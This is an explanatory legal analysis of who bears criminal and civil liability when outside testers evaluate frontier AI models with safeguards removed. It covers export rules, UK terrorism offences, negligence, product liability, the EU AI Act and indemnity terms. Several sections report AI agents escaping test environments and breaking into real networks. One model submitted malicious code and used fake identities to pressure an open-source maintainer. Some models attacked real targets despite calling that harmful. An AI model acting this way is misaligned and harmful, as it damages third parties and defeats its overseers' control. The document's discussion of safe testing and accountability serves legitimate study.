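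The government is more likely to stop a test than to prosecute anyone for it, because the act lets the attorney general seek an injunction against someone who "is about to" violate it. Developers can avoid this risk by leaving weapons-design questions to cleared specialists, as Anthropic did. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Energy Department staff were testing Claude in a top-secret environment.

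### Part 810 and unclassified nuclear help

An answer about nuclear technology can create legal liability even if it is not Restricted Data. The Energy Department's Part 810 regulations control unclassified assistance to foreign nuclear programs. They implement a section of the Atomic Energy Act that bars people from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. Like the deemed-export rule, they can apply when a foreign national receives the technology inside the United States.

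The department generally authorizes ordinary civilian reactor technology for a list of countries that includes Canada and the UK. Technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel needs specific authorization for every country, and people testing a model for weapons risk would naturally ask about those subjects. The rules don't cover public information or the results of fundamental research.

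Criminal liability requires a willful violation, so a developer that did not realize an answer came under Part 810 would be unlikely to face prosecution. The Department of Energy can also impose civil penalties, however. A prosecutor would have a plausible case if the developer's lawyer had told it to get authorization first and it showed a Canadian tester an unpublished enrichment method anyway. Sorting questions by subject works well to limit this risk, because most biology and cyber tests do not need to involve enrichment.

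### British offenses of possession and collection

Under British law, merely having weapons information can be a crime. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect or record information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to possess a document that contains it. Since 2019 the offense has also covered viewing such a document over the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

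In *R v G* and *R v J* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that prosecutors must show that the defendant had the document, knew they had it and knew what kind of information it contained. The information must also, by its nature, be of practical help to a terrorist, but prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A Briton in London who saves usable weapons instructions from the model meets these conditions. The Canadian would too if she flew to London with the transcript on her laptop.

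Liability then depends on the defense of "reasonable excuse". The act gives academic research and journalism as examples. A commissioned test for a company may not be academic research, but other excuses can qualify, and finding a danger so that the developer can fix it is a strong one. AISI's staff have an even stronger excuse, since testing models is their job. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defense, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent before a case in England and Wales can proceed.

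The excuse applies only while the tester has a legitimate reason to hold the material. A tester who keeps the transcripts at home after the contract ends, out of curiosity or for a future project, would find it much harder to justify having them. The contract should therefore specify why testers need the material, where they may keep it and when they must delete it.

Section 54 of the same act covers providing or receiving instruction in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Again, the prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose at the outset. It is a defense that the person acted wholly for a purpose other than terrorism, which closely fits a safety test. Whether a model's answer counts as instruction by its developer is untested. The UK's defense for testing models for child abuse imagery does not cover either of these terrorism offenses.

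### Prosecutions so far and the real risks

No prosecutor in the United States or Britain appears to have charged anyone for evaluating an AI model. Prosecutors had their clearest opportunity after OpenAI's agents carried out a series of breaches in summer 2026, but no criminal charges had been filed over them as of October 13, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). California's attorney general filed a civil suit against the company in November (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

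Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, replies that companies can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. His argument has some force against a tester who leaves a network open after seeing a model escape through one. But knowing that an escape might happen again is weaker than knowing about a particular intrusion, so Bailey's reading fits the law better.

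Individuals may be easier to prosecute than companies. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming program. A tester supervising a cyber exercise who watched the model attack a real hospital and didn't stop it would be in a similar position.

Honest testers face little risk of prison under section 842(p), the biological and chemical weapons statutes or the material-support law, because they lack the required knowledge or intent. The same is true of aiding and abetting, even though the developer has removed the safeguards on purpose. Fear of prosecution is still understandable, because words such as "assist" and "distribute" seem to describe the test.

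The greater risks come from ignoring a specific warning, such as by sending nuclear weapons information outside cleared channels, exporting something after a lawyer has said it needs a license, or handling dangerous agents without registration. Section 58 is different because an honest tester in London can meet every element of the offense and must then rely on the reasonable excuse defense. A conviction is very unlikely, but the tester should record the test's purpose in writing before opening the first transcript.

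## Civil liability when a test harms someone

Someone injured by a test can sue for damages without waiting for a prosecutor to act. No court appears to have decided such a claim over an outside test of an AI model. The closest cases are two California suits against OpenAI over tests it ran itself, and neither has reached trial.

A negligence claim has four elements. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind for which courts award damages. A contract between the developer and the tester may determine who ultimately pays the damages.

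### When an agent acts outside the test environment

Suppose the nonprofit in the example test leaves an internet connection open by mistake. The model finds it, breaks into a Sacramento clinic's network and wipes the prescription records.

Duty is unlikely to be the main dispute. California's Civil Code imposes a general duty of ordinary care. Courts hesitate to find a duty mainly when a defendant failed to protect someone from a danger it had not created, and here the developer and the nonprofit created the danger together.

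To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, US judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If checking the network costs $2,000 and an open connection carries a 5 percent chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $25,000, so skipping the check is careless. Courts rarely have real figures, but the comparison still counts against a defendant who omitted a cheap precaution.

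The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to call such an escape unforeseeable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models, one more than the company first reported. All four began in environments built by the same evaluation partner. The partner's materials described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude online. The earliest break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. A defendant could plausibly claim that nobody expected the January incident, but a tester who repeats the mistake in 2027 could not plausibly make that claim.

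A defendant who followed common practice can still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though most tugs did not carry them, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

The nonprofit built the network, so it would probably bear most of the fault for the clinic's loss. Switching off the model's safeguards was not careless in itself, because the test required it, but it left the network as the main barrier. A careful developer would therefore ask for evidence that the network was closed before opening the accounts. If its model had already escaped from the same partner's environment, the developer would struggle to justify not asking.

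The developer and the nonprofit probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming the model. An intervening act that breaks the chain of causation normally comes from another person or from nature, and a model is neither. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute foreseeability or point to someone else's fault, so the developer could blame the nonprofit's open connection. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit law group, relies on the section in its September 2026 suit over OpenAI's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group was not the victim of the attack,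 so it may have to establish its right to sue before a court considers the new section.

The clinic's patients have the better claim for damages. If a missing record leads to a wrong dose, the patient has a bodily injury, for which courts routinely award damages. The clinic may have lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused negligence damages to businesses that had lost income during a long gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The clinic would have to argue that wiped records are damaged property, and courts disagree on whether they are.

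A state can sue without proving this kind of loss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, treats the Hugging Face attack as part of a public nuisance and as unfair competition. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their public safeguards, in an environment they could break out of.

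In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major lab has identified. That is a weak answer to a charge of carelessness after *The T.J. Hooper*. The attorney general wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take profits from the risky parts of its business. No outside tester was involved, but the same theory could apply to a commissioned test, and such an order could cost a large developer more than paying damages to a clinic.

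### When a tester misuses the model

Suppose the network is closed, but the US citizen on the team uses the model to write ransomware and extorts the clinic with it. He is liable for the loss but probably cannot pay, so the clinic will also seek compensation from the nonprofit and the developer.

An employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule usually doesn't cover crimes that staff commit for personal reasons. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not liable for an auditor who had posted his colleagues' payroll data online out of a grudge. US states apply different tests for employer liability, but the nonprofit would have a similar argument.

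The clinic would then have to show that the nonprofit or the developer was careless in giving this man access. A later crime by someone else often relieves a careless party of liability. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of case law that many US courts follow, makes an exception when the likelihood of such a crime is what made the party's conduct careless. For example, if a hotel guest is robbed, the theft does not excuse a hotel that gave the thief the key to the guest's room. Misuse is the obvious danger of an unmitigated model, so the man's crime alone is unlikely to protect a careless developer.

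The dispute would therefore be mostly about breach. A developer that checked his identity and employment, gave him a named account and capped his usage would have a good defense, because reasonable care does not require catching every liar. A promise not to read transcripts makes him harder to catch, but the developer could partly compensate with automatic alerts for unusual usage volumes or log-in times, which reveal little about the test itself.

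The clinic would also have to prove that the unmitigated model made a difference. If the man could have written the same ransomware with a public model, the developer's decision to remove the safeguards did not cause the loss. In a biology case, the best evidence might be the nonprofit's report, which would support a later victim's claim if it found that the model helped substantially, or the developer's defense if it found no help.

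### When outputs or log-ins leak

When a leak leads to harm, the case also involves a criminal whom neither party chose to trust. The closest precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the widow of a man killed in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks sued the US government and a private laboratory for failing to secure the bacteria. Florida's supreme court ruled that a laboratory handling such materials owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent their theft and spread. The court decided only whether that duty existed, and the government later settled for $2.5 million.

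A victim of an attack that used a leaked Nipah protocol would rely heavily on *Stevens*. The developer would answer that text is less dangerous than a vial, because a thief still has to obtain the virus and grow it. That difference is real, and courts outside Florida can reject the ruling. Still, its reasoning applies fairly well to a team that has deliberately drawn out the most dangerous answers a model can give.

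Whether the developer or the nonprofit breached its duty depends on who held the leaked material. If the nonprofit kept the only transcripts on an unencrypted laptop, the developer has a strong defense. If a password was stolen, both could be at fault. The nonprofit should have guarded the password, but the developer decides whether the account requires a second form of identification and when the account closes. If the thief logs in a month after a three-week test has ended, the developer will have trouble explaining why the account still worked.

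Causation is often harder to prove for leaked text than for leaked access to the model, because a stolen account leaves logs. A leaked protocol can circulate for years, and the victim would have to show that the attacker got it from the test transcript rather than from a journal or another model.

### Is a test model a product?

An injured outsider who has never seen the test plan may struggle to prove carelessness. Product liability can make her case easier, because a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. In many US states, though, a claim about a product's design depends on whether a safer design was reasonable. She would have to show that the model without safeguards is a product, that the developer supplied it and that it was defective.

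US courts have mostly refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on a mushroom guide, and the court held that a book's contents are not a product, although it suggested that software might be one. On that reasoning, a developer would not face product liability for a weapons protocol itself. An agent that breaks into a clinic looks more like a malfunctioning machine. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. Further rulings could come from *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of suits that a California judge has coordinated as complex litigation.

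A product liability claim over a test version is weaker on whether the developer supplied it commercially. California's founding case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), applies strict liability to an article that a manufacturer markets "knowing that it is to be used without inspection for defects". A developer gives testers a model without safeguards so that they will inspect it. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a product claim over a free risk-scoring tool for judges, partly because nobody had distributed it commercially. However, the Restatement counts some free transfers as distribution if they promote another commercial activity, and a developer commissions tests partly to prepare a commercial release. A US court would probably side with the developer, but there is little precedent.

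The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer because it expressly covers software, even if customers use it only through the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Like *Winter*, the directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover a protocol as such. Manufacturers cannot reduce what they owe by showing that a third party's act contributed to the damage, which would matter if a hacker exploited a defect.

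A manufacturer has a complete defense if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Read literally, this definition could cover giving a model to a testing firm in Paris. But under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general guide to EU product rules, handing over pre-production units for testing does not count as placing them on the market. The guide does not bind courts and was not written for this directive, but its definitions closely match the directive's.

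The defense is strongest for an unreleased model and weaker for one closely related to a model already on sale. Missing safeguards do not decide whether the defense applies, because a model without filters can be an ordinary commercial product. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers one such model, Mythos 5, by invitation.

Whether a test version is defective depends on what went wrong. It is working as the developer intended when it explains how to grow a pathogen at a tester's request, but not when it attacks third parties during an exercise. The testers asked only for a model that would not refuse their requests, and it was still supposed to stay within the limits of its task.

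Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that they do not use professionally, such as family photographs. The directive does not apply in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity but probably not software supplied on its own.

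### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test shows how these rules might divide a loss between a tester and a developer. Between July 25 and 28, agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

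| Setting | Who controlled it | How it stood in July |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | AISI | On by choice, so that agents could download tools |
| Cyber filters | AISI, using permission it had as a trusted partner of the developers | Off by choice |
| Task instructions | AISI | No ban on approaching outsiders; in some runs an error made the task look impossible within its limits |
| Monitoring | AISI | General security alerts only, nothing built to watch the test live |
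| The model's tendencies | Anthropic or OpenAI, through training | Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad reasoning |
| Acceptance of the code | The project's maintainer | Refused |

If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, claimants in England would cite *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). In that case, boys from a youth detention center escaped from their officers and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because its officers controlled the boys and the damage was a likely result of an escape. AISI had at least as much control over its agents. A court would be unlikely to blame the maintainer for believing a deception produced by AISI's test.

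AISI has itself published much of the evidence of breach. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so a safer setup was feasible. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action. In its defense, AISI could cite common practice and say that it did not anticipate behavior this severe. But English courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course or extent.

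AISI could also argue that safer tests are less informative. For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), staff simulated everything outside the model, so no action could reach anyone. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results. This would justify some realism, but not open access to the whole internet if a list of approved download sites would have met the need.

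The same researchers produced evidence on causation in a report that accompanies AISI's (2026) summary of the work, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. They replayed the moment before the attack with a simulated internet and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Even after 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed with an order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

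A claimant only has to show that a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and based on those figures, a plain prohibition probably would have. The experiment is an imperfect guide because the prohibition appeared in a summary alongside the 16 other edits, whereas a real tester would put it in the opening instructions. An effective network restriction would have prevented the harm whether or not the model followed the prohibition.

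The case against Anthropic is weaker. It trained the model and allowed AISI to switch the filters off, but it did not control the network, the instructions or the monitoring, and its customer was a specialist government body. Much would depend on when Anthropic first had evidence of its own models' break-ins and whether it told AISI. It disclosed them on July 30, two days after AISI stopped the test. OpenAI would be in a harder position if GPT-5.6 Sol's run had caused the loss, because it had known about the Hugging Face incident for at least four days. However, OpenAI had also warned AISI by disclosing the incident publicly.

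An English court can let the victim recover the whole sum from any defendant responsible for the same damage, then divide it among the defendants according to what is just and equitable. On the published facts, AISI would probably bear most of the loss, perhaps all of it. The division could be different in a future case. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared frequently went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked directly, they described it as harmful to real people. A developer now has less excuse for supplying such a model without warning the tester.

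Many victims would still have recovered little, because English law, like California's, rarely awards negligence damages for purely financial loss. The users of an open-source project are often businesses, and a business whose only loss was the cost of cleaning its systems might have no claim.

### Computer-misuse law for the people running a test

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorized. A tester whose agent breaks into a real system lacks that knowledge if the tester believes the network is closed. A more serious offense covers recklessness about damaging a system, but it also requires knowing that the act is unauthorized. The statute can apply when the tester is in London and the target is in Germany.

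The protection ends once the tester knows what is happening. If the British tester sees the model attacking a named company and restarts the run to see how far it gets, it is hard to call the next intrusion an accident. AISI shut down all runs within an hour of the alert, which would help its staff in any inquiry.

Some of what Mythos 5 did may not have been hacking. Anyone can open an account on GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and propose a change to public code. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, but since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) a breach of terms has been a doubtful basis for a federal hacking claim. The malicious code is more serious because, if it had run on other people's machines, it would have given the agent unauthorized access.

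Victims can also sue under US hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a business recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, usually if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. Negligence law tends to exclude this kind of financial loss, but a claim under the Act requires intentional access, and Congress expressly ruled out suits for negligent design of software. The clinic in Sacramento could therefore have no claim under either law, because its loss was purely financial and the intrusion was accidental. California's own computer-crime law also requires knowing access, so the suit over Hugging Face will require proof that OpenAI, and not only its agents, had the necessary knowledge. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for such unintended acts.

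### Suing a government tester

Britain gives AISI no general immunity from negligence claims. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, the government is liable for wrongs by its staff much as a private employer is. But the claimant usually has to sue in Britain. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a US federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit against Ethiopia for allegedly infecting his computer with spyware, because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. An American software maintainer who sued AISI in an American court would probably lose for the same reason.

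In the United States, CAISI has more protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits against the United States for federal employees' negligence but excludes choices that involve policy judgment. The government could argue that leaving internet access on was a judgment about how realistic a national security test should be. That argument would not work if an employee had ignored a mandatory written rule to close the network, because the rule left the employee no choice. Clear safety procedures therefore make tests safer but also make the government easier to sue when staff ignore them. The act also excludes strict liability claims and claims for injuries suffered abroad. Private developers and contractors cannot claim the policy-judgment exclusion as their own, so a victim who cannot sue CAISI has more reason to sue them.

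### Does the EU's research exemption cover a test that escapes?

In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's break-ins, including whether they had affected organizations based in the EU. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

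Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but makes an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

The exception does not fit an accidental escape well. The act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company that believes its sandbox is closed is not running such a trial. AISI's test comes closer because internet access was deliberately enabled, but the agents' assigned target was still a simulated network. As a British government tester, AISI also does not have a model developer's duties under the act.

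The Commission has a better argument that does not depend on the exception. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strong for a model already on sale in the EU, because the exclusion covers only what happens before release. It is weaker for an experimental model that the developer never sold, because the Commission would have to treat the experiment as part of a released model's development.

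In the example test, the developer could therefore face an EU inquiry if the model reached a German server, particularly if the developer had already released a version of that model in Europe. The AI Act gives the server's owner no right to damages, so the owner would have to sue under national law. A German or English court would normally apply German law because the damage happened in Germany. German law allows claims for breach of a statute that protects people in the claimant's position, but it is unsettled whether the act's duties for these models fall under this rule.

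## Indemnities, waivers and insurance

A developer and a testing organization can agree by contract on what they will claim from each other and who pays in the end, but not on what a court will award an injured outsider. Suppose patients of the Sacramento clinic win damages from the nonprofit after the test model wipes their records. If the developer has given a waiver, meaning a promise not to sue the nonprofit, the nonprofit still owes the patients the full amount. The same is true if the developer has given an indemnity, but the nonprofit can then make the developer cover the damages. Only immunity, which normally takes a statute, would stop the patients from recovering from the nonprofit.

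Writing on AI policy often uses these terms loosely. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose "indemnifying" safety research, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the same verb. But the commitments Longpre and colleagues drafted only limit what a company may do to a researcher, and would not require the company to pay the researcher's damages.

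### Promises not to sue

The 2024 proposal was meant for people who test released products without an invitation. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading AI companies forbade jailbreaks and much other safety research. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Under the proposed legal commitment, a company would not threaten or sue anyone who did good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorized under hacking law, drop copyright-law claims over bypassed technical locks and waive any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. A separate commitment would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

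In return, researchers would test only the agreed systems, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep sensitive details confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues put most weight on the condition that companies could not judge researchers' good faith at their own "sole discretion". Without that condition, a company could withdraw its promise whenever it disliked the findings. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

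Companies have adopted the idea to different degrees. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reported that in 2024 Meta and Anthropic still reserved that discretion, and that their promises covered only traditional security flaws. OpenAI had extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protections.

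HackerOne runs programs through which firms reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In January 2026 it published standard wording, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An adopter promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them to the authorities, even if they bypassed its technical protections. HackerOne also advises that adopters should not decide alone what counts as good faith and may not remove the protection retroactively. These terms address the main complaint from 2024.

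It is less clear that the leading developers have accepted them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over their own programs. HackerOne names Anthropic as a client, but each client has to adopt the AI wording separately. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's own policy is that researchers should do only the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. That suits someone reporting a software bug, but someone testing for dangerous abilities has to find out the full extent of what the model can do.

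In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of abuse and safety risks, but it excludes jailbreaks from the program (OpenAI, 2026). A bounty is a payment for findings, so researchers need separate wording to protect them from lawsuits.

The EU's Code of Practice contains the promise most relevant to unmitigated models. According to the copy in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories generally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over the testing or the publication of findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the model, unlawfully access or misuse confidential user data, use their access to endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must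 also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

However, the promise appears in the part of the Code about monitoring models after release. The appendix on outside evaluations before release has no equivalent, so a nonprofit testing an unreleased model would need its own clause. The Code is also not a contract between the tester and the developer, so a tester might struggle to enforce it in court, and a signatory that retaliated would mainly risk trouble with its regulator.

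A commissioned tester needs a waiver less than an uninvited one does, because the developer has asked for the test. The two could still dispute the test's scope or the publication of its results. For example, the developer might claim that the tester disclosed trade secrets by reporting that the model had helped a novice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, recommends that the agreement include a safe harbor and specify which activities it protects and when the protection ends. It warns that evaluators who fear a lawsuit may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. It also recommends preserving whistleblowers' rights and agreeing on what the evaluator will do if a court orders it to hand over confidential material.

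### Prosecutors, export agencies and strangers

In September 2019, two employees of the security company Coalfire broke into a county courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire to test security, and the men carried a letter that said so. But the state agency's permission did not bind the county, and the county sheriff arrested them. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case after about four months.

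A developer's waiver also protects researchers only from civil liability, according to Longpre and colleagues, who recommend that governments provide any protection against prosecution. The developer's permission does help with crimes that depend on a lack of permission, such as unauthorized access to the developer's own servers. But the developer cannot give permission on behalf of the clinic. HackerOne's statement says that it does not bind third parties, and GitHub tells researchers that it cannot authorize testing on behalf of other companies.

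Export agencies are not parties to the contract either. Only BIS or DDTC can license the release of controlled information to the South African tester. A clause that lets every member of the team read every answer would show that the developer intended the release.

A promise not to report a tester could make an export problem worse, because the developer's lawyers may hesitate until it is too late to get credit for voluntary disclosure. The contract should therefore allow each party to disclose an export violation and require it to tell the other first, where time allows.

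Third parties harmed by a test keep their claims because they never agreed to waive them. If a test agent damages the clinic's network, HackerOne's framework does not reduce what the nonprofit owes the clinic or its patients. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, therefore overstated the framework's effect when he said it would shield security firms from much of the related AI liability if something went wrong.

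A company can make a lawsuit by a third party less likely. When a report to GitHub affects another company's service, GitHub promises not to identify the researcher to that company without written permission. It also gets the company's written commitment not to sue before sharing even non-identifying details. An AI developer could do the same when testers find a flaw in someone else's software. This would help much less after an actual intrusion, because the victim will want to know who was responsible.

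### What an indemnity has to settle

The most important term in an indemnity is which party must cover the other's losses. Ordinary software contracts often require customers to cover claims that arise from their misuse of the service. If the developer reused such a clause for the example test, the nonprofit would have to pay for claims arising from conduct the developer had requested. The nonprofit would want the developer to cover those claims instead, on the grounds that the developer built the model and gets much of the benefit from the findings.

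A sensible compromise is for each party to cover what it controls. The nonprofit would be responsible for its network, passwords and staff, and the developer for the model's unexpected behavior and for harm that occurs even though the nonprofit followed the agreed plan. But an escape like the one that hit the clinic involves an open network and unexpected model behavior, so the contract also has to specify who pays when both contributed.

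Under California's Civil Code, a promise to indemnify the nonprofit against "liability" lets it collect as soon as it becomes liable, while a promise covering "damages" or "costs" normally requires it to pay first. Unlike a wealthy company, a small charity cannot pay a large judgment and wait for reimbursement.

Defense costs need their own clause because they arise even if the lawsuit fails. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a window maker had agreed to defend a builder against claims over the window maker's work. A jury found that the window maker had not been negligent, but the California Supreme Court still required it to pay its share of the builder's legal costs. If the nonprofit signed a similar promise, it could owe a large sum for the developer's lawyers even if it did nothing wrong in the test. The parties can avoid this by stating that neither has to fund the other's defense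 unless a court finds fault.

Most indemnities have a cap, and vendors often set their own at about a year's fees. If the tester pays nothing for access, that formula makes the developer's indemnity nearly worthless. A fixed sum is clearer, and the contract should also specify whether defense costs count toward it.

Indemnities usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and they may exclude gross negligence or departures from the test plan. Excluding ordinary negligence would defeat the purpose, because most lawsuits over an accident will allege it. California law also voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows to be unlawful when doing it. If the US citizen on the team knowingly sends controlled answers abroad without a license, the developer's advance promise to cover his fine would be unenforceable.

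No agreement or payment can transfer a tester's prison sentence to someone else or restore a lost right to export. The developer could probably reimburse the nonprofit for a civil penalty for an accidental export violation, because the nonprofit did not know that the act was unlawful. BIS would still record the violation under the nonprofit's name and could treat a later violation more severely.

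Developers rarely publish their agreements with testers, and no published contract for a frontier evaluation appears to show who must compensate an injured third party. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists four subjects for an agreement (access, security, independence and legal protection), but its discussion of legal protection does not cover third parties' losses. CyberScoop describes Anthropic's terms as an attempt to "broadly indemnify" the company, but the passage it quotes is a disclaimer of warranties, which limits what a user can claim from Anthropic and does not oblige anyone to cover Anthropic's own losses.

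### Who pays for a $50 million loss

Suppose a test causes injuries with damages of $50 million. The nonprofit has an annual budget of $5 million and, on a generous assumption, could raise the full $5 million. The developer can pay any amount, and there is no insurance. The table ignores legal costs and assumes that the developer's promises cover liability, so the nonprofit does not have to pay first.

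| Contract term | A court holds only the nonprofit liable | A court holds only the developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | Nonprofit pays $5 million; victims go without $45 million | Developer pays $50 million |
| Nonprofit indemnifies developer, up to $2 million | Same as with no indemnity | Nonprofit pays $2 million; developer pays $48 million |
| Nonprofit indemnifies developer, no cap | Same as with no indemnity | Nonprofit pays $5 million and closes; developer pays $45 million |
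| Developer indemnifies nonprofit, up to $2 million | Nonprofit pays $5 million; developer pays $2 million; victims go without $43 million | Developer pays $50 million |
| Developer indemnifies nonprofit, no cap | Developer pays $50 million | Developer pays $50 million |

An indemnity from the nonprofit covers little of the developer's loss. With the cap, the developer recovers 4 percent, and the nonprofit pays 40 percent of its annual budget. Without the cap, the developer recovers at most 10 percent and puts the nonprofit out of business. The clause therefore serves mainly as a threat, which could discourage the nonprofit from accepting the most dangerous tests.

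An indemnity from the developer matters most when the developer is not liable itself. If the indemnity is capped at $2 million, however, the nonprofit still closes and the victims still lose most of what they are owed, even though that cap looks generous beside the nonprofit's budget. The cap would have to be $45 million for the victims to be paid in full, and $50 million for the nonprofit to keep its own money.

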